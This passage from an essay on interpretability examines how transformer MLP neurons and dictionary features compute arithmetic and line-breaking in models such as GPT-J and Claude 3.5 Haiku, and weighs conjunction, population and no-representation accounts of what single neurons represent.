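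The neurons' roles also differed by layer. Those in MLP layers 14 to 18 mainly read the helices for the two inputs, which attention had brought together at the last token, and helped build a helix for the total. Those in layers 19 to 27 mainly read the helix for the total and pushed GPT-J's output towards an answer.

It is still unclear how the neurons turn the weighted sums into the new helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use identities like the one for cos(u + v), but could not isolate the calculation. The helix for the total also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, and they suggest that the model's gated neurons may be the reason. They cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which particular neurons implement a collection of rules of thumb instead of one algorithm. A helix doesn't rule this out, since neurons that implement rules of thumb could also read from a helix.

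### Features for pairs of digits

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) took a different approach to the same kind of sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several apparently unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, with 30 million units of its own, to approximate what the MLP layers do. Only a few of these units, called features, are active at a time, which makes it easier to tell what each one responds to. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method.

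For 36 + 59, the features formed two routes. The first approximated the sum and led to a feature for sums near 92. The second determined the final digit exactly. In it, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two routes gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues compare features like the one for 6 and 9 to entries in a lookup table.

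The same feature was also active outside ordinary sums, for example in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit. Suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the answer, but it changed the features for the sum, which in turn changed the answer.

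A feature's effect can also depend on which other features are active. In (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 pushed Claude towards saying "9", but signs that the calculation was unfinished activated other features that used the 9 to reach 27.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Their second network only approximates Claude, and it uses Claude's attention patterns, which the method does not explain. The change in output from 1995 to 1998 is stronger evidence than the diagram of routes, because they made that change in Claude itself.

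### Comparing two positions in a line

Deciding when to start a new line in fixed-width text is closer to the spatial tasks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its full stop and the space before it, so Claude should start a new line.

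Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, trained separately from Claude, and found ten whose activity depended on the number of characters so far. Each was most active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges were wider for larger counts. About two features were active for most counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

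The ten features also described a continuous, twisting curve that Claude's average activity followed as the count rose from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in that average activity. Replacing the activity in those dimensions with the average for a different count changed where Claude broke the line.

Claude then has to compare the count with the line width. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, do this part of the work, not MLP neurons. A head multiplies matching components of two lists and adds up the products. Suppose a circle represents both quantities, with angle u for the count and angle v for the width. The head's total is then

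cos u × cos v + sin u × sin v = cos(u − v)

which is greatest when count and width are equal. If the head first rotates one circle by a fixed angle, the peak moves to a fixed difference, such as a width slightly greater than the count. Gurnee and colleagues found a rotation of this sort, although the real curve is more complicated than a circle. If Claude instead represented each quantity by a single number, the head could only multiply the two, and the product would keep growing without any peak where the line was nearly full.

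A single attention head is ambiguous in much the same way as a gain-modulated unit. The first of three heads gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The other two had different offsets, and the sum of all three separated the values across the whole range. The last step is to determine whether the next word fits in the space remaining. Claude represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum is enough to compare them. A readout of this kind that Gurnee and colleagues built ranked a place that needed a new line above one that did not 91% of the time.

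The result may not hold in every detail for all models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the study with open models, including Llama 3.1-8B, and some of its findings differed from Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

### Neurons and dictionary features

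The modular-addition studies and Kantamneni and Tegmark's measurements in GPT-J are about actual neurons, but the feature for 6 and 9 and the ten features for character count come from dictionaries that researchers trained afterwards. This difference matters because a dictionary can contain units for narrow combinations of conditions even when the model has no neurons for them.

The nine-case example shows how. With the lamp at the centre of the retina, the step-gain units u(0, −10), u(0, 0) and u(0, 10) have these activities:

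| Eye position | u(0, −10) | u(0, 0) | u(0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A dictionary could have one feature for each row and one for each of the six similar rows for the other retinal positions. It would reproduce the activity of all nine units perfectly with only one feature active at a time. Each feature would stand for one combination of lamp and eye position, including "lamp at the centre, eyes at 0°", even though no single unit is selective for that combination. Training favours dictionaries that use few features at once, so it would tend to produce this one.

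Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the continuous curve as two descriptions of the same activity, and they acknowledge that dictionaries make a model harder to interpret by breaking it into many small pieces. The feature for 6 and 9 might likewise be one piece of a smoother pattern, such as a position on the helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models. Swapping this feature for another shows that the corresponding pattern of activity affects Claude's answer. Researchers would have to record the neurons themselves while varying both numbers, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did in GPT-J, to find out whether any neuron responds specifically to that pair of digits.

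## What the three views imply for transformer MLP neurons

The three views differ on how to interpret a neuron from the clock example and Claude's feature for 6 and 9. Both respond to combinations of two numbers, and we know something about how each response affects the answer.

### A neuron that favours the wrong answer

The clock neuron with a phase of 0° is most active for 12 and 12. In the nine pairs, out of 144, that activate it most, both numbers are within an hour of 12, so the obvious label is "both numbers are near 12".

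A neuron with phase p needs an output weight of cos(c + 2p) for each possible answer, where c is the answer's angle. The table shows the calculation for 2 + 2, where only five of the 12 neurons are active. Each active neuron adds its activity times its output weight for an answer to that answer's score.

| Phase | Activity | Effect on 4 | Effect on 5 | Effect on 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.87 | 1.00 |
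| 240° | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 270° | 1.73 | 0.87 | 1.50 | −1.73 |
| 300° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.73 | −1.00 |
| 330° | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Total score | | 2.73 | 2.37 | −1.37 |

The network needs the 0° neuron to get the right answer, 4, even though the neuron raises the score for 12 and lowers the score for 4. It lowers the score for 5 even more, and without it 4 and 5 would tie at 3.23.

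On the conjunction view, the neuron's activity represents that both numbers are near 12, which is false when they are 2 and 2. In the view's defence, the output weights fit this content, since 12 + 12 = 12 on a clock and the neuron adds most to the score for 12. The same is true of neurons at every phase, so their outputs could be treated as votes, some of them mistaken. But removing a mistaken vote should help, whereas removing this neuron produces a tie.

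On the population view, the content belongs to two weighted sums over all the neurons, one for the cosine of the total and one for its sine. On the no-representation view, the neuron is like the cubic term in the formula for the kite's height. Both views fit this neuron better than the conjunction view does, but they differ on whether anything represents the total before the network has added up the contributions.

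*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives a more general version, in which each neuron has a separate phase for each number. A neuron's average contribution to the right answer, taken over all combinations of phases, is 4/(3π²), or about 0.14. This average is the same for every pair of inputs, including those half a turn apart, where the simpler arrangement fails. A single neuron's contribution ranges from −0.54 to 2, so it is weak evidence of whether an answer is right.

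### A feature for two digits

The conjunction view does much better with Claude's feature for 6 and 9. On this view, the feature represents that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This fits how Claude uses the feature, which leads to the feature for sums ending in 5.

A supporter of the population view can accept that the feature has this content but attribute it to many neurons, because the feature comes from a dictionary and need not match any single neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports Williams's argument that researchers cause confusion by using "feature" for both the vehicle and the content. Here the content can be a conjunction even if the vehicle is a pattern across the layer.

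The no-representation view is less convincing for this feature than for the clock neuron. The feature may be an intermediate step between the digits and the answer, but anyone can check whether the two numbers end in 6 and 9. In that respect, it is more like a partial product than a term in a series.

A single neuron could also do this job. Suppose u and v are the angles of the two final digits on a circle with 36° per digit, so that 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Consider the neuron

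h = ReLU(cos(u − 216°) + cos(v − 324°) − 1.9)

The two cosines add up to 2 for 6 and 9, and to at most 1.81 for any other pair, so the neuron is active for only one of the 100 pairs. Without the constant of −1.9, it would be active for 41 of them and would behave much like the clock neuron. How well a neuron fits the conjunction view therefore depends partly on its threshold.

The example also shows how a neuron in GPT-J could read from the helix and still implement one of the rules of thumb that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports in that model.

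### Testing for representation

Engineers often call any internal activity of a network a "representation". *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) repeats Kieval's warning that the success of "representation learning" doesn't show that networks represent things in the philosophical sense.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for the philosopher's sense, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also adopts. A pattern of activity must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property. Harding doesn't present these as a complete theory, but turns each into an experiment:

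- To test for information, train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activity, and try it on new inputs.
- To test for use, change the activity so that probes become less certain about this property but make the same predictions about others. The model's output should get worse in a way that fits the property.
- To test for misrepresentation, take an input that the model gets wrong and change the activity so that probes give the property's true value. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activity misrepresented the property.

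The feature for 6 and 9 does fairly well. Swapping it for the feature for 9 and 9 in the journal citation changed only the last digit of the predicted year, the kind of specific effect Harding asks for. The swap also shows how such a feature could misrepresent its input, because the feature for 9 and 9 was then active for a volume number ending in 6, and the answer was wrong in the corresponding way. To find a case that occurs without intervention, a researcher could look for a sum that Claude gets wrong while the wrong digit feature is active, then see whether activating the right one corrects the answer.

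The label "both numbers are near 12" doesn't fit the clock neuron's activity. Under that label, the correct activity for 2 and 2 is presumably zero, but setting it to zero makes the answer worse. Reading the two weighted sums together as an angle works better. They give 120° for 2 + 2, and changing them to give 150° would change the answer from 4 to 5.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a similar example from a trained network. The network takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs whether both pairs match or both differ. A simple algorithm would compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers could not match the steps of this algorithm to groups of neurons, but they could match them to axes of a rotated space of neuron activities. Each axis is a weighted sum of the activities of neurons,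 so the state that represents "these two are the same" involves many neurons, each of which can also contribute to other states.

Geiger and colleagues also show that misrepresentation depends on which algorithm we take the network to be carrying out. Suppose the network gives the wrong answer for one pair of inputs. An algorithm with that exception built in would describe the network perfectly, and the answer would not count as a mistake under it. To call the answer an error, we need a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception. For the modular-addition networks, training provides that reason because it penalised wrong sums.

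What counts as an error is less clear in a language model, because its training rewards predicting text. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a model that predicts the next token well is not misrepresenting anything "by its own lights". If a character in a story can't add, "85" might be the best prediction after "36 + 59 =". But correct addition is still the standard in some cases. In the journal citation, Claude predicts the year correctly because it adds correctly, so the feature's relation to the digits helps explain the success, as Shea's account requires. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends that account for artificial systems because it doesn't depend solely on biological evolution.

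*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes Harding's third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. Dropping the criterion wouldn't justify the clock neuron's label, which doesn't fit how the network uses the neuron.

The same paper objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. Under Harding's approach, the feature for 6 and 9 would need one verdict for sums and another for journal citations, although it seems to do the same job in both. *Use and usability* (2026) accepts multiple verdicts more readily, allowing that a state can acquire new roles and that there may be several legitimate answers to what it is used for.

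### How close the parallel with parietal cortex is

MLP neurons resemble gain-modulated units in the ways that matter most to the basis-function account. They combine signals nonlinearly, later stages take weighted sums of their activity, and one set of units can support many outputs. The 12 clock neurons produce the scores for all 12 answers, just as Pouget and Sejnowski's units supply both an eye-centred and a head-centred output. The hidden units of the Zipser–Andersen network resemble MLP neurons even more closely, because gradient-based training shaped them too.

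One difference is that the residual stream carries a transformer's inputs past the MLP block. A later layer can read the original digits from the stream even if the neurons have discarded them, so there is less need for the neurons to preserve every distinction, as a general basis does. For the same reason, a later layer's access to some fact is weak evidence that the fact came from the neurons. The importance of this direct route varies between networks, and it contributes little to the scores in the modular-addition network that Yip and colleagues studied.

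The inputs to an MLP neuron in a language model can also be harder to interpret than those to a parietal neuron. A neuroscientist chooses where the light appears and where the monkey should look, so both variables are known before recording starts. The MLP neuron's input weights pick out directions in the residual stream, and researchers have to work out what those directions represent. If they get this wrong, their label for the neuron will probably be wrong too.

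Many neurons also take part in several computations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other. Other neurons respond to texts with nothing obvious in common. This might matter less than it seems to, because Cammarata has proposed that much of the apparent mixture comes from neurons generalising across related patterns (cited in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026).

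Researchers know every weight in a transformer and can alter any neuron, so the experiment proposed earlier for parietal cells, raising the gain of selected cells by 20%, is simple to run here. Raising the gain of the 0° clock neuron by 20% for 2 + 2 would change the scores for 4, 5 and 12 by −0.10, −0.17 and 0.20.

In a deep model, however, the output weights give only a neuron's immediate effect. Harding points out that we could know everything a network does with each number and still know very little about how it uses information about higher-level properties. If we change a neuron's activity, later layers may also compensate, or respond strangely because the altered activity never normally occurs. So although use and error are much easier to measure in a transformer than in a monkey, the results still need careful interpretation.

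### When to trust a neuron's label

Researchers often label a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. This would work perfectly for the thresholded neuron for 6 and 9. For the 0° clock neuron, the nine strongest pairs account for only 28% of its total activity over all 144 pairs, so the label "both numbers are near 12" leaves out most of what the neuron does.

Repeating responses can be more misleading. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, which adds modulo 59, some neurons' responses repeat 12 times as one of the numbers goes from 0 to 58. A response like this that peaks at 0 is at 0.99 of its peak for 5, 0.98 for 10 and 0.95 for 15. A researcher who saw only these examples might wrongly label the neuron "multiples of five", although its response is at 0.99 of its peak for 54 and only 0.39 for 55.

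A neuron's output weights are a useful check on a label based on its activity. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and that raises the scores of answers in that range. Its effect matches its activity, which makes the label more credible. To classify neurons, they multiply a neuron's activity on each problem by its effect on the right answer, then check whether the problems that stand out fit a rule. This is better than using activity alone, but it could still miss the role of the 0° clock neuron in 2 + 2, which helps by lowering a wrong answer's score more than the right answer's.

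When many neurons respond to different parts of the same continuous quantity, labeling the quantity's subspace, the set of directions in which the activity varies with it, is usually better than labeling each neuron. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* also describes the circles that represent numbers in language models. A label for each circle would be more informative than separate labels for all the neurons that read it. The best unit for explaining how the network reaches its answer may be the weighted sum that a later stage takes.

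Experiments on subspaces can also mislead. Harding warns that removing the directions that carry one property can also remove information about another property that shares some of those directions. An experimenter might then attribute the effect to the wrong property.

There is also good evidence that single neurons are often useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as dictionary features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. In a task that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded steps such as city to state, and changing their activity changed the answer. Using neurons also avoids having to train a dictionary.

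The arithmetic results point the same way. Nikankin and colleagues reproduced most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic performance with only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer, and their rules covered 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* discusses work on a Qwen model in which short descriptions of neurons predicted when they would be strongly active.

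These are good reasons to start with neurons when looking for the cause of a behaviour or a way to change it, but they are weaker evidence for the conjunction view. A small group of neurons can control a behaviour without each having its own content, as the five active clock neurons do for 2 + 2. A description that predicts strong activity may also predict moderate activity poorly, and moderate activity makes up most of the 0° clock neuron's contribution. Researchers can check for this by removing a neuron on inputs where its label is false. If the answers get worse, the neuron does something the label leaves out.
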